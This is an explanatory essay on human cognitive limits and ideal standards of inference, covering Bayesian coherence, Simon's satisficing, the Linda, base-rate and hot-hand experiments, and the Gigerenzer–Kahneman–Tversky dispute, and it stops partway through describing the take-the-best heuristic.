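# Human cognitive limits and ideal standards of rational inference

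## What are the ideal standards of inference, and what does it mean to hold someone to them?

An ideal standard of inference is a rule for belief or choice, such as logical consistency or the laws of probability, that applies regardless of what humans can compute. Philosophers, economists and psychologists use such rules to judge how well people reason, and ordinary people apply them to one another without naming them. Suppose Ruth visits her elderly father every week. She has found unpaid bills in a drawer and a pan burnt dry on the stove, and he has told her the same story twice in an hour. When Ruth says she isn't sure anything is wrong with his memory, her sister replies, "You saw the evidence, so you must know."

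The sister has used a rule about what the evidence supports to draw a conclusion about what Ruth thinks. Scholars in several fields disagree about whether anyone may reason this way about people, who have little time, limited memory and systematic biases. They disagree partly about the standards themselves and partly about what people do with them.

### Logic, probability and choice

Logic supplies two standards for beliefs, consistency and closure. A person's beliefs are consistent if they could all be true together, and closed if she believes everything that follows logically from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives a short argument that, in classical logic, a person whose beliefs are closed is also consistent if she never believes both a claim and its negation. If her beliefs were inconsistent, all but one of them would together imply that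 the remaining one is false. Since her beliefs are closed, she would then believe both that remaining claim and its negation.

Neither rule settles how to repair a gap. Ruth may believe that anyone who burns a pan dry has a failing memory, and that her father has done so. She could conclude that his memory is failing, or decide that her generalisation was too strong. The philosopher Gilbert Harman used such cases to argue that logic describes relations among claims and does not directly specify how to change one's beliefs.

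Most beliefs also come in degrees. Ruth might be 60 per cent confident that her father is ill. Her degrees of belief are coherent if they follow the laws of probability: none is negative, the degrees for a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1, and her degree of belief in any claim is the sum of her degrees for the possibilities in which it is true.

The best-known argument for coherence is about betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person believes a claim to degree 0.75 and its negation to degree 0.30, which adds up to more than 1. If her betting matches her beliefs, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one worth $100 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets collects $105 and pays out $100 whatever happens. Critics reply that a confident person may hate betting,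 and that losing $5 is a practical harm, which doesn't explain what is wrong with the beliefs themselves. Some defenders of coherence therefore argue from accuracy. They point out that for any incoherent set of degrees of belief, some other set would be closer to the truth however things turned out.

Bayesian updating is the matching standard for changes of belief. Bayes' rule gives the new degree of belief in a hypothesis H after evidence E:

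P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Two urns look the same from outside. In urn A, 70 per cent of the balls are red and the rest are blue; in urn B, 30 per cent are red and the rest are blue. Someone picks an urn by tossing a fair coin and draws one ball. Before the draw, there are four possibilities: urn A and red (0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35), urn A and blue (0.15), urn B and red (0.15), and urn B and blue (0.35). The ball is red, so both blue possibilities drop to zero and the remaining two add up to 0.5. Doubling them makes them sum to 1 again and keeps their ratio the same. The degree of belief in urn A has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, and that in urn B has fallen to 0.3. In *Conservatism in human information processing*, the psychologist Ward Edwards called this the formally optimal rule for revising opinions, and reported that people revise theirs in an orderly way but more cautiously than the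 rule requires.

The starting figure of 0.5 came from the coin, but Ruth has no coin, and coherence alone does not determine her starting probability. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent starting point. Objective Bayesians add further conditions, for instance that a person should spread her belief evenly over the possibilities unless she has a reason not to. On the subjective view, two sisters could look at the same unpaid bills, both follow Bayes' rule exactly, and still reach different conclusions about their father, so telling even an ideal reasoner "You saw the evidence" is not enough to show what she should have concluded.

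The usual standard for choices is to take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this rule its modern foundation in 1944 by showing that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions ranks risky options as if by expected utility.

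All of these standards assume what philosophers call logical omniscience, which means believing every logical consequence of what one believes. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory, saw how odd the result could be. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reproduces, he imagined a person who must bet money on a remote digit of pi. Because the digit is a matter of pure mathematics, a coherent person can have no doubt about it, so she would have to compute it before betting, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that any attempt would end in paradox.

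### Simon's proposal

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American political scientist and economist Herbert Simon began from the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his surroundings well, has a stable order of preferences and can calculate which action ranks highest. Simon found no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed replacing economic man's "global rationality" with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have.

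One of Simon's illustrations is the sale of a house. The owner decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, he must take or refuse each before he sees the next, and he sells to the first buyer who meets his price. He would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but he may never have both offers at the same time. In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for any given day, which is the amount the owner could expect on average if he kept the house past that day and set his prices as well as possible from then on. To calculate it, he would need to know the probability of every offer on every later day. An owner who lacks this knowledge can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities.

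Simon later called this way of choosing satisficing. A person sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. The level can rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. Satisficing can save a great deal of effort. For two chess positions, Simon estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. A player looking for a good move rather than the best one could get by with examining fewer than 100. But setting the level can be difficult. A buyer who takes the first car on the lot has set it too low, and working out the right level may be as hard as finding the best car.

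The term "bounded rationality" dates from 1957 and now covers good reasoning or choice by any agent with limited information, time, memory and computing power. These limits are severe. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and later work puts the number nearer four. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* opens with the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of a person with only 140 logically independent beliefs. Checking those beliefs for consistency by going through every combination of true and false would involve about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases and take Cherniak's imagined supercomputer 20 billion years.

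Simon's proposal doesn't settle whether the old standards still apply. In his early work he wrote of people who "satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize", which makes satisficing second best and keeps expected utility as the measure of success. Many readers have taken him to make the bolder claim that satisficing is itself the standard of rational choice for humans. On that reading, an owner who sells his house by satisficing has no failing that needs an excuse.

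A heuristic is a simple procedure that uses part of the available information to reach a judgement. Ruth uses one if she asks only whether her father still recognises his old friends, and ignores the bills and the stove. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard. People who rely on Ruth's question have a bias if they nearly always see illness too late, whereas their errors are random if they sometimes see it too early and sometimes too late. Because every bias is defined relative to a standard, anyone who disputes the standard can also dispute the bias, and psychologists have disagreed for decades about which of the famous examples are biases.

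### What people do with a standard

Much confusion comes from mixing up three kinds of theory. A normative theory sets the standard for evaluating a judgement or decision. A descriptive theory explains or predicts what people actually do. A prescriptive theory recommends what they ought to do, given both the standard and their abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with arithmetic, where the normative standard is Giuseppe Peano's short list of axioms defining the natural numbers and their addition and multiplication. The axioms don't describe what goes on in people's heads, and teachers don't use them to teach children to add. A good curriculum for six-year-olds differs from one for adults because their minds differ, although the correct sums are the same for both.

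A description of how people do arithmetic still depends on standards of correctness in one respect. If a child looks at 2 and 2 and writes 22, an observer has to decide whether the child was adding incorrectly or correctly putting the digits side by side. Calling the answer a mistake in addition assumes that the child was trying to add.

It helps to distinguish four uses of standards: evaluating a belief, advising a person, blaming a person, and inferring what a person believes or values. In *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, Florian Steinberger (2019) distinguished the first three, calling them evaluations, directives and appraisals, and argued that philosophers of logic had talked past one another by mixing them up. He illustrated the differences with a case from ethics. A man lends his bicycle to a friend whose car has broken down, and she dies in an accident on the way to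 work. Lending the bicycle was wrong by the principle that the right act is the one with the happiest results. Yet nobody would blame the lender, and the principle could not have guided him, because he could not have foreseen the accident.

Ruth's sister could be doing any of these things. She may be evaluating Ruth's doubt and judging that it fits poorly with the bills, the pan and the repeated story. How tired or distracted Ruth was doesn't affect that evaluation, just as a flawed proof is invalid even if no reader could have found the flaw.

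If the sister wants to advise Ruth, she needs a rule that Ruth can follow. Ruth can't follow "Believe whatever your evidence supports" if she can't tell what it supports, but she can follow "Write down each incident for a month and show the list to his doctor."

Blame depends on what the sister can reasonably expect of Ruth. Steinberger notes that a layperson is not at fault for missing a mathematical relationship that a working mathematician would see at once, but may be at fault for a simple arithmetic error that a little more thought would have prevented. The sister could fairly expect more if Ruth were a nurse. Blame also doesn't depend only on what Ruth noticed, because people are sometimes to blame for failing to notice.

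The sister's remark, taken literally, is an inference from a rational standard, though. An ideal reasoner who had seen what Ruth saw would believe that the father's memory is failing, so Ruth must believe it. This conclusion is a factual claim about Ruth's mind. If it is true, Ruth is hiding something, perhaps from herself, when she says she isn't sure. People infer values the same way. Someone who sees a neighbour turn down a better-paid job may conclude that she cares more about her free time than about money, because a rational person would make that choice only if she did.

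It is easy to slide from one use of "should" to another. "She should know by now" can be a reproach, or a prediction like "the train should be here by now". A speaker who starts with the reproach may end up treating the prediction as established.

### The objection from bounded rationality

In its simplest form, the objection is that an ideal reasoner in Ruth's position would believe that her father is ill, but Ruth is not an ideal reasoner, so she may not believe it. She came across the signs weeks apart, in the middle of other worries, and may never have put them together, or a bias may have misled her when she did. Her "I'm not sure" may therefore be accurate. Some people add that it is disrespectful to overrule a person's own account of her mind by appealing to what an ideal reasoner would believe.

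This objection is to inferring what a person thinks from what a rational person would think. It applies equally to inferring her values from her choices, because someone who chooses badly may want something quite different from what her choice would indicate if she had chosen well.

Another objection based on human limits is that a standard nobody can meet is too demanding. Under closure, anyone who accepts Peano's axioms would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including theorems whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. Steinberger points out that this is a serious problem for a rule meant as advice or as a basis for blame, but not for one used only to evaluate. Likewise, the argument about Ruth's limits doesn't change the evaluation of her belief, since her doubt may be sincere and still fit the evidence badly.

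## Do the classic experiments show that people reason badly?

The objection from bounded rationality assumes that people fall short of the ideal standards. Before 1970, many psychologists thought that people came quite close to them. In *The rationality wars*, a memoir of the dispute that followed, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2024) recalls a 1967 review in which Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach surveyed 110 articles and concluded that the laws of statistics were a good first approximation to human inference. Edwards's finding that people revise their beliefs in an orderly but overcautious way fitted this picture well enough.

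In the early 1970s two Israeli psychologists, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, began publishing short word problems that most people got wrong. They argued that people judge probabilities with a few heuristics, which often work but also produce predictable errors. Their research became known as the heuristics-and-biases programme. Its best-known results concern a woman called Linda, the neglect of base rates (how common something is in the relevant group) and the "hot hand" in basketball.

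### Linda

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave students a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

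Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be more probable. In general, "A and B" is never more probable than B alone. This is the conjunction rule, and it follows from the laws of probability. Yet 89 per cent of the students with no training in statistics ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", as did 85 per cent of a group of Stanford doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory.

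Tversky and Kahneman explained the result by representativeness, a heuristic in which people judge how probable something is by how well it fits a mental model or stereotype. Linda sounds like a feminist and unlike a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller" even though it is less likely to be true. Other students ranked the same statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, and the average rankings for resemblance and probability were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98). When the researchers said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, nearly everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

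A description can also fit a group better than another does while applying to fewer of its members. In one group of Stanford students, 68 per cent thought it more representative of a woman at Stanford to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds than to weigh more than 135. In a second group, 78 per cent recognised that more of the women there weighed over 135 pounds than between 124 and 125.

The researchers then tried to make the error harder to commit.

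| Version of the Linda question | Respondents | Share favouring "feminist bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 students | 85% |
| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 119 students | 82% |
| Same scale, but "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 students | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for an imagined $10 prize | 60 students | 56% |
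| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Some of these versions addressed the worry that when "bank teller" appears next to "feminist bank teller", readers might take it to mean a teller who isn't a feminist. In that case, their answer would not be an error. Readers have less reason to do this when they rate each statement on a scale, and the phrase "whether or not" should rule it out. More than half of the students still got it wrong. However, Tversky and Kahneman noticed that some readers may have taken "whether or not" as a hint that Linda had feminist leanings.

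Doctors made the same error in their own field. In one problem a woman has a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91 per cent of the internists ranked a rare symptom together with a common one as more likely than the rare symptom alone. Of the 62 who answered a question about how they had read the problems, 60 said they had not assumed that a symptom listed alone was the patient's only one. In a later discussion with another group of doctors, most seemed surprised and dismayed at their mistake.

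Most of the later criticism concerns the word "probable". Its dictionary meanings include "plausible" and "having an appearance of truth", which have little to do with mathematics. People also expect a speaker to say only what is relevant, and the description of Linda is irrelevant if all that matters is that one group contains the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, therefore argued that people sensibly look for a meaning under which the description counts. They gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the conjunction rule. They then asked the students to explain "probability" to an imaginary foreigner who didn't know the word. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical. Of the 15 students who had broken the rule, 12 gave no mathematical explanation.

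In another experiment, students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, which gave the description a use, and then judged the probabilities. The share who broke the rule fell from 88 to 59 per cent, and from 82 to 27 per cent among students who thought aloud. Hertwig and Gigerenzer had no explanation for this larger drop.

Asking about frequencies has a still stronger effect. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and had students estimate how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of 20 students broke the rule in one experiment, and 3 of 23 did in the next. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect in 1983 with a question about heart attacks. When they asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of students gave a higher figure for the smaller group. When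 they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, 25 per cent did.

Tversky and Kahneman thought this effect occurs because counting individual cases helps people see that one group lies inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought it occurs because "how many" removes the ambiguity of "probable". To separate the explanations, Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women, said that Linda was one of them chosen at random, and asked for probabilities. Of 24 students, 67 per cent broke the rule. When they asked "how many" without giving the number of women, only 16 per cent of 25 students did. The samples were small, but the wording clearly matters. People also obey the rule more often when they estimate numbers than when they rank statements, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute up to half of the frequency effect to this difference.

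The meaning of "probable" can't explain mistakes in questions that don't use the word. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence turned up in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but its share of greens looks more typical of the die, and 65 per cent of those playing for real money chose it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer replied that players may have thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens in any order. On that reading, the longer option is about twice as likely as the shorter one (0.082 against 0.041). This is possible, but it doesn't explain why 56 per cent of students preferred to bet on the feminist bank teller.

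*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern 2021) offers a different defence. In its example, a student named Latif will choose among four law schools, with probabilities of 38 per cent for Yale, 30 for Harvard, 20 for Stanford and 12 for NYU. "Yale" is a good guess about where he will go, and "not Yale" is a strange one, although it is more likely to be true. On the paper's account, people who guess trade accuracy against informativeness, and it can be reasonable to give up some of one for more of the other. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Linda is a bank teller and an 8 per cent chance that she is a feminist bank teller. The second answer is much more informative and only slightly less likely to be true. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that people rate the statements as guesses, which may not be a mistake, depending on how the question is put, and is understandable even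 when it is.

*Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* (2025) develops the related idea that a guess is a compressed summary of everything a person thinks might happen, much as a small image file keeps only some of a photograph's detail. In four experiments, models built on this idea accurately predicted how people made and interpreted guesses.

Tversky and Kahneman had considered a version of this explanation in 1983. They agreed that "feminist bank teller" would be a good answer to "What do you think Linda is up to these days?" but doubted that people interpreted a request to rank by probability that way. They also pointed out that the explanation doesn't cover numerical estimates or bets. A bet pays only if the statement is true, regardless of how informative it is.

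It is therefore hard to say how many people reason badly about Linda, but it is fewer than 85 per cent. Many of those who chose the feminist bank teller may have been sensibly answering a different question. Still, the bets and the doctors' rankings show that people often judge by fit when they should be thinking about whether one group contains the other. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review of more than three decades of studies, concludes that the error is robust and affects experts as well as laypeople. People who make it know the rule but fail to apply it. In the dice problem, 76 per cent of another group of students picked the correct argument when it was shown beside the tempting one.

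### Base rates and the mammogram problem

Suppose that 1 per cent of the women who attend a screening programme have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of the women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of the women without it. A woman has had a positive result. How probable is it that she has cancer?

Bayes' rule gives:

P(cancer given positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8 per cent

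The physician David Eddy reported in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Clinical Medicine* (1982) that about 95 out of 100 doctors put the probability of cancer given a positive mammogram between 70 and 80 per cent. They seem to have confused it with the probability of a positive mammogram given cancer, which is 80 per cent. In doing so they ignored the base rate, the proportion of women who have cancer, which here is 1 per cent.

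The same problem is much easier with whole numbers of women. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 have a positive mammogram. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also have a positive mammogram. So 103 women have positive results and 8 of them have cancer, which is again about 7.8 per cent. Psychologists call these numbers natural frequencies, because they resemble the counts a doctor would build up by seeing patients one after another. The 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare cancer is, so nobody has to multiply by the base rate. Percentages don't have this advantage, even if one calls them frequencies, because "80 per cent of women with cancer" doesn't show how few women have cancer.

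*On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 1996) reported that stating problems in natural frequencies roughly tripled the share of answers that agreed with Bayes' rule. The share reached about 50 per cent in Gigerenzer's experiments with Ulrich Hoffrage and about 75 per cent in those of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, 2017) combined 226 estimates from 35 articles and found much lower averages. On average, 4 per cent of people solved problems stated in probabilities and 24 per cent solved those stated in natural frequencies. In both formats, people did better when the problem included a diagram or directly gave the totals they needed.

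The format makes a large difference, but three-quarters of people still fail when the problem is given in natural frequencies. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (2018), Patrick Weber, Karin Binder and Stefan Krauss found that many participants had turned the whole numbers back into probabilities and then got lost in the calculation. Habits from school may partly explain this.

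Kahneman and Tversky's best-known evidence of base-rate neglect had another weakness. In a 1973 experiment, people read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. The researchers told them that the sketches were drawn at random from a set describing 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. One sketch contained nothing relevant to either profession, so the best answer was 30 per cent, but the median answer was 50 per cent. Gigerenzer objected that the researchers had made up the sketches, and that people might reasonably have doubted that the selection was random. He and his colleagues repeated the study but had people draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, and by his account the neglect largely disappeared.

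Base-rate neglect is better evidence of poor reasoning than the Linda problem. It is hard to find a sensible reading of the mammogram question that makes 75 per cent the right answer, and a doctor who gives a patient that figure will frighten her needlessly. But "neglect" overstates what people generally do. Kahneman and Tversky cited a study of disease classification by the psychologists Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower as proof that people disregard base rates, but Gluck and Bower had written that people underused the base rates without ignoring them. Most people can't combine three percentages correctly in their heads, and their mistakes tend to go in the same direction. This seriously limits how well they can reason about medical tests, but it is weaker evidence of how a doctor reasons after seeing hundreds of positive mammograms and remembering how few of those patients turned out to be ill.

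### The hot hand

Basketball fans, players and coaches believe in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next one. In *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky found that 91 of 100 fans held this belief. Asked to imagine a player who makes half of his shots, the fans estimated on average that he would make 61 per cent of shots taken just after a hit and 42 per cent of those taken just after a miss.

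The researchers checked the belief against the records of the Philadelphia 76ers. On average, the players made 51 per cent of their shots after a hit and 54 per cent after a miss. Game records are hard to interpret, because defenders may guard a successful player more closely and he may attempt harder shots. The researchers therefore had 26 college players take about 100 shots each, from a distance at which they usually made about half. The players did only slightly better after three hits in a row than after three misses, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the hot hand was an illusion, and that people see patterns in random sequences. For three decades textbooks presented the hot hand as one of the clearest cases of a widespread false belief.

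Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had based their benchmark on the assumption that a player without a hot hand would, on average, have the same success rate after hits as after misses. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018), the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo proved that this assumption is false for sequences of limited length.

Three tosses of a fair coin are enough to see why. For each of the eight equally likely sequences, we can calculate the share of heads among the tosses that come immediately after a head (H).

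| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Share that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | H, H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| THT | T | 0 |
| TTH | none | – |
| TTT | none | – |

The average of the six shares is 5/12, or about 42 per cent, even though the tosses are independent. Across the whole table, eight tosses follow a head and four of them are heads, as expected. The average share is lower because it gives every sequence the same weight. HHH contributes two heads and HTT contributes one tail, but each sequence counts once, so sequences in which heads cluster get too little weight.

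The same problem arises when a researcher calculates a success rate for each player and then averages the rates. For a player who makes half of 100 shots purely at random, the expected success rate is about 46 per cent after three hits in a row and about 54 per cent after three misses. This player would therefore appear to shoot about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The college players shot slightly better after hits, which put them well above that benchmark. After correcting for the bias, Miller and Sanjurjo estimated that these players were about 13 percentage points more likely to score after three hits than after three misses.

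The fans may still exaggerate. In *The Hot Hand: A New Approach to an Old "Fallacy"*, Andrew Bocskocsky, John Ezekowitz and Carolyn Stein (2014) studied professional games, allowing for the difficulty of each shot, and found that recent success raised a player's chance of scoring by between 1.2 and 2.4 percentage points. This figure isn't directly comparable with the fans' estimates because it measures recent success differently, but it doesn't support a 19-point gap after a single shot.

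The hot hand is now the weakest of the three cases as evidence of human irrationality. The original study was meant to show that fans believed in something that didn't exist, but the corrected data suggest that it does exist. Fans may still misjudge the size of the effect, but showing this would require a careful comparison of what they expect with what players do. The researchers, their reviewers and a generation of readers with statistical training were among those who misjudged random sequences in this case.

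### The 1996 exchange over norms

Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the researchers' arithmetic. Gigerenzer objected more generally that Kahneman and Tversky used the wrong standards to decide what counts as an error. They replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), and he answered in the same issue of *Psychological Review*.

Frequentists understand probability as the share of cases in a long series, so to them it makes no sense to speak of the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller. Gigerenzer objected to treating the rival view, that such probabilities do make sense, as a standard everyone must meet. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that most people would apply the conjunction rule if asked whether a patient is more likely to die within a week or within a year, and would answer "within a year". Gigerenzer replied that people who sometimes follow a rule are not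 obliged to follow it always. If the patient is already close to death, a sensible person may answer "within a week" because she takes the question to compare the coming week with the rest of the year.

He also complained that the programme picked a rule first and filled in a story afterwards. In one well-known problem, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness to an accident says that the cab was blue, and a court finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the cab was blue is 0.12/0.29, or about 41 per cent, but most people say 80. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum noted that the court had tested the witness on equal numbers of blue and green cabs. A witness who knows that blue cabs are rare may be more reluctant to report one on the street, so his error rates there could differ from those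 in the test. The 41 per cent figure assumes that they are the same, which the problem doesn't state.

Gigerenzer also objected that "representativeness" was a label that could be made to fit almost any result. A researcher can use it to explain why people neglect base rates, and when people give base rates too much weight, as Edwards's cautious subjects did, can say that they started from the base rate and adjusted too little. Gigerenzer wanted models that predict when people will go wrong.

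Kahneman and Tversky answered that people also misjudge frequencies, which no statistician thinks meaningless. They had asked students how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but the median estimates were 13.4 for the first question and 4.7 for the second. Gigerenzer replied that he had never claimed that all frequency judgements were sound, and that if different people answered the two questions, no individual had contradicted herself. That is a fair point about coherence, but the two medians can't both be accurate for the same four pages.

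In *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* (2000), the philosopher Peter Vranas examined the arguments about norms one by one and found that the two sides had partly misunderstood each other. Kahneman and Tversky took Gigerenzer to deny that any standards apply to judgements about single events. Gigerenzer told Vranas he meant only that they had assumed such standards without defending them.

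Vranas then tried to supply the defence. A frequentist may refuse to call a person's confidence that Linda is a bank teller a "probability", but people are still more or less confident that she is, and we can ask what their degrees of confidence ought to be like. Even without numbers, it seems unreasonable to be highly confident both that Linda is a bank teller and that she isn't. The betting and accuracy arguments for coherence apply to beliefs about Linda as much as to beliefs about dice. Gigerenzer replied that a norm must be justified for each situation. Vranas answered that Gigerenzer would then have to say what is wrong with the general arguments for coherence.

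They also disagreed about overconfidence. In a typical experiment, people answer general-knowledge questions and say how sure they are of each answer. When they say they are 90 per cent sure, they are right perhaps 75 per cent of the time. Gigerenzer maintained that this violates no law of probability, because confidence in one answer and the share of correct answers in a series are different things. Vranas replied that the experiments compare the share of correct answers with a level of confidence that the person expresses repeatedly. He borrowed an example from Kahneman and Tversky, of a surgeon who is 99 per cent confident of a patient's full recovery but is right only 75 per cent of the time when she is that confident. Any patient would prefer a surgeon whose confidence matched her results. Vranas conceded that this example doesn't straightforwardly show that overconfidence about quiz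 questions is an error.

Vranas conceded more about the content of problems. He agreed that nobody should apply a statistical formula without checking its assumptions, and that the cab problem shows why. But he thought the problem involves uncertainty about the facts to which statistical standards apply, not a conflict between the standards. People in the engineer and lawyer experiment may have used an uninformative sketch because they assumed, as they would in conversation, that the researcher had a reason for supplying it. Vranas thought this explains why they ignored the base rate but doesn't by itself justify ignoring it.

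Vranas's argument about standards is stronger than Gigerenzer's. Nothing in Gigerenzer's critique shows that a person may reasonably be more confident that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. But coherence is a standard for degrees of belief, and the experimenters saw only rankings. A student who took "probable" to mean "plausible" may have ranked the feminist bank teller higher and still had coherent beliefs. A psychologist must infer what she believes from what she wrote before concluding that she committed a fallacy, and Gigerenzer was right that Kahneman and Tversky sometimes made this inference too quickly.

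### Which effects have replicated

Since about 2011, psychologists have repeated many famous experiments with larger samples, and a good number did not replicate. The classic biases have held up better than much of the field. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, replicated strongly. A framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as lives lost, also replicated, but it was smaller than in the original study. Two of the effects that did not replicate came from research on priming, the claimed influence of an incidental image, such as a flag or money, on people's attitudes.

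Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions about choices between gambles with 4,098 people in 19 countries. *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk* (2020) reports that 94 per cent of the items replicated, though the effects were somewhat weaker. Lewend Mayiwar and colleagues repeated nine problems about judging probability, taken from Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 article on representativeness, with 623 people. *Revisiting Representativeness Heuristic Classic Paradigms* (2024) reports that eight of the nine gave the original result.

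Not every classic result has replicated. In a 1973 study, Tversky and Kahneman reported that people overestimate how often certain letters come first in a word, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. Gigerenzer and two colleagues repeated the study in 1998 and found no systematic bias of that kind. Gigerenzer described this as the only attempt to replicate the original up to 2024, even though it appears in many textbooks.

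Replication can show that a pattern of answers is real, but not that the answers are mistakes, because a misleading question will mislead a new sample as reliably as the old one. The type of experiment also changed. In the 1960s, participants typically sat in front of a physical device and learned from experience, and Tversky's own doctoral research gave each of them 1,000 trials. The later experiments used a paragraph of text and took a few minutes. People's judgements differ systematically between situations they have experienced and those they have only read about, which may explain much of why research described people as good intuitive statisticians in 1967 and poor ones in the following decade.

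If the biases were as damaging as some popular accounts suggest, we might also expect to find evidence that they harm people. Gigerenzer, Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig searched more than a thousand articles for evidence that incoherent judgements or choices had lost anyone money, damaged their health or shortened their life, and found none. Their result gives some reason to doubt claims that the conjunction fallacy distorts security policy or the assessment of nuclear accidents. It is weaker evidence that the biases are harmless, because a short questionnaire can't measure what happens to people afterwards. It also doesn't apply to errors of fact such as the doctors' estimates, because a doctor whose judgements are coherent can still be wrong about how many women with a positive mammogram have cancer.

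## Can simple rules do better than ideal methods?

Kahneman and Tversky treated heuristics as shortcuts that save effort but lose some accuracy. On that view, a person with unlimited time and computing power would not need them. Gigerenzer argues that in many real situations a simple rule that leaves out most of the information is more accurate than a method that uses all of it. If he is right, even someone with a supercomputer should sometimes use the simple rule, and departing from the ideal method is not always a mistake.

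He calls the underlying idea ecological rationality. A heuristic is rational to the extent that it fits the environment in which someone uses it, and fit is judged by success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with how birds feed. Where the plants are full of insects and few insects fly, a bird that picks insects off leaves eats better than one that catches them in the air, but elsewhere the second bird may do better. Simon had made a similar point by comparing rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the person's abilities as the other.

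Gigerenzer's research group uses the term "adaptive toolbox" for the heuristics that people choose from to suit the task. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Research Report 2009–2010* compares people to mechanics, who reach for a particular wrench or gauge instead of hitting everything with a hammer. The group holds that evolution, learning and culture all contribute heuristics to the toolbox.

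### Take-the-best

The best-known simple rule is take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, presented it as a way to answer questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It relies on cues, which are facts that point towards an answer without guaranteeing it. One cue is whether a city has a football team in Germany's top division. Among pairs of large cities where only one has such a team, the city with the team is larger in 87 per cent of cases. This percentage is the cue's validity.

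A person who uses take-the-best goes through these steps:

1. If she has heard of only one of the cities, she chooses it. If she has heard of neither, she guesses. If she has heard of both, she goes on.
2. She recalls what she knows about both cities on the most valid cue.
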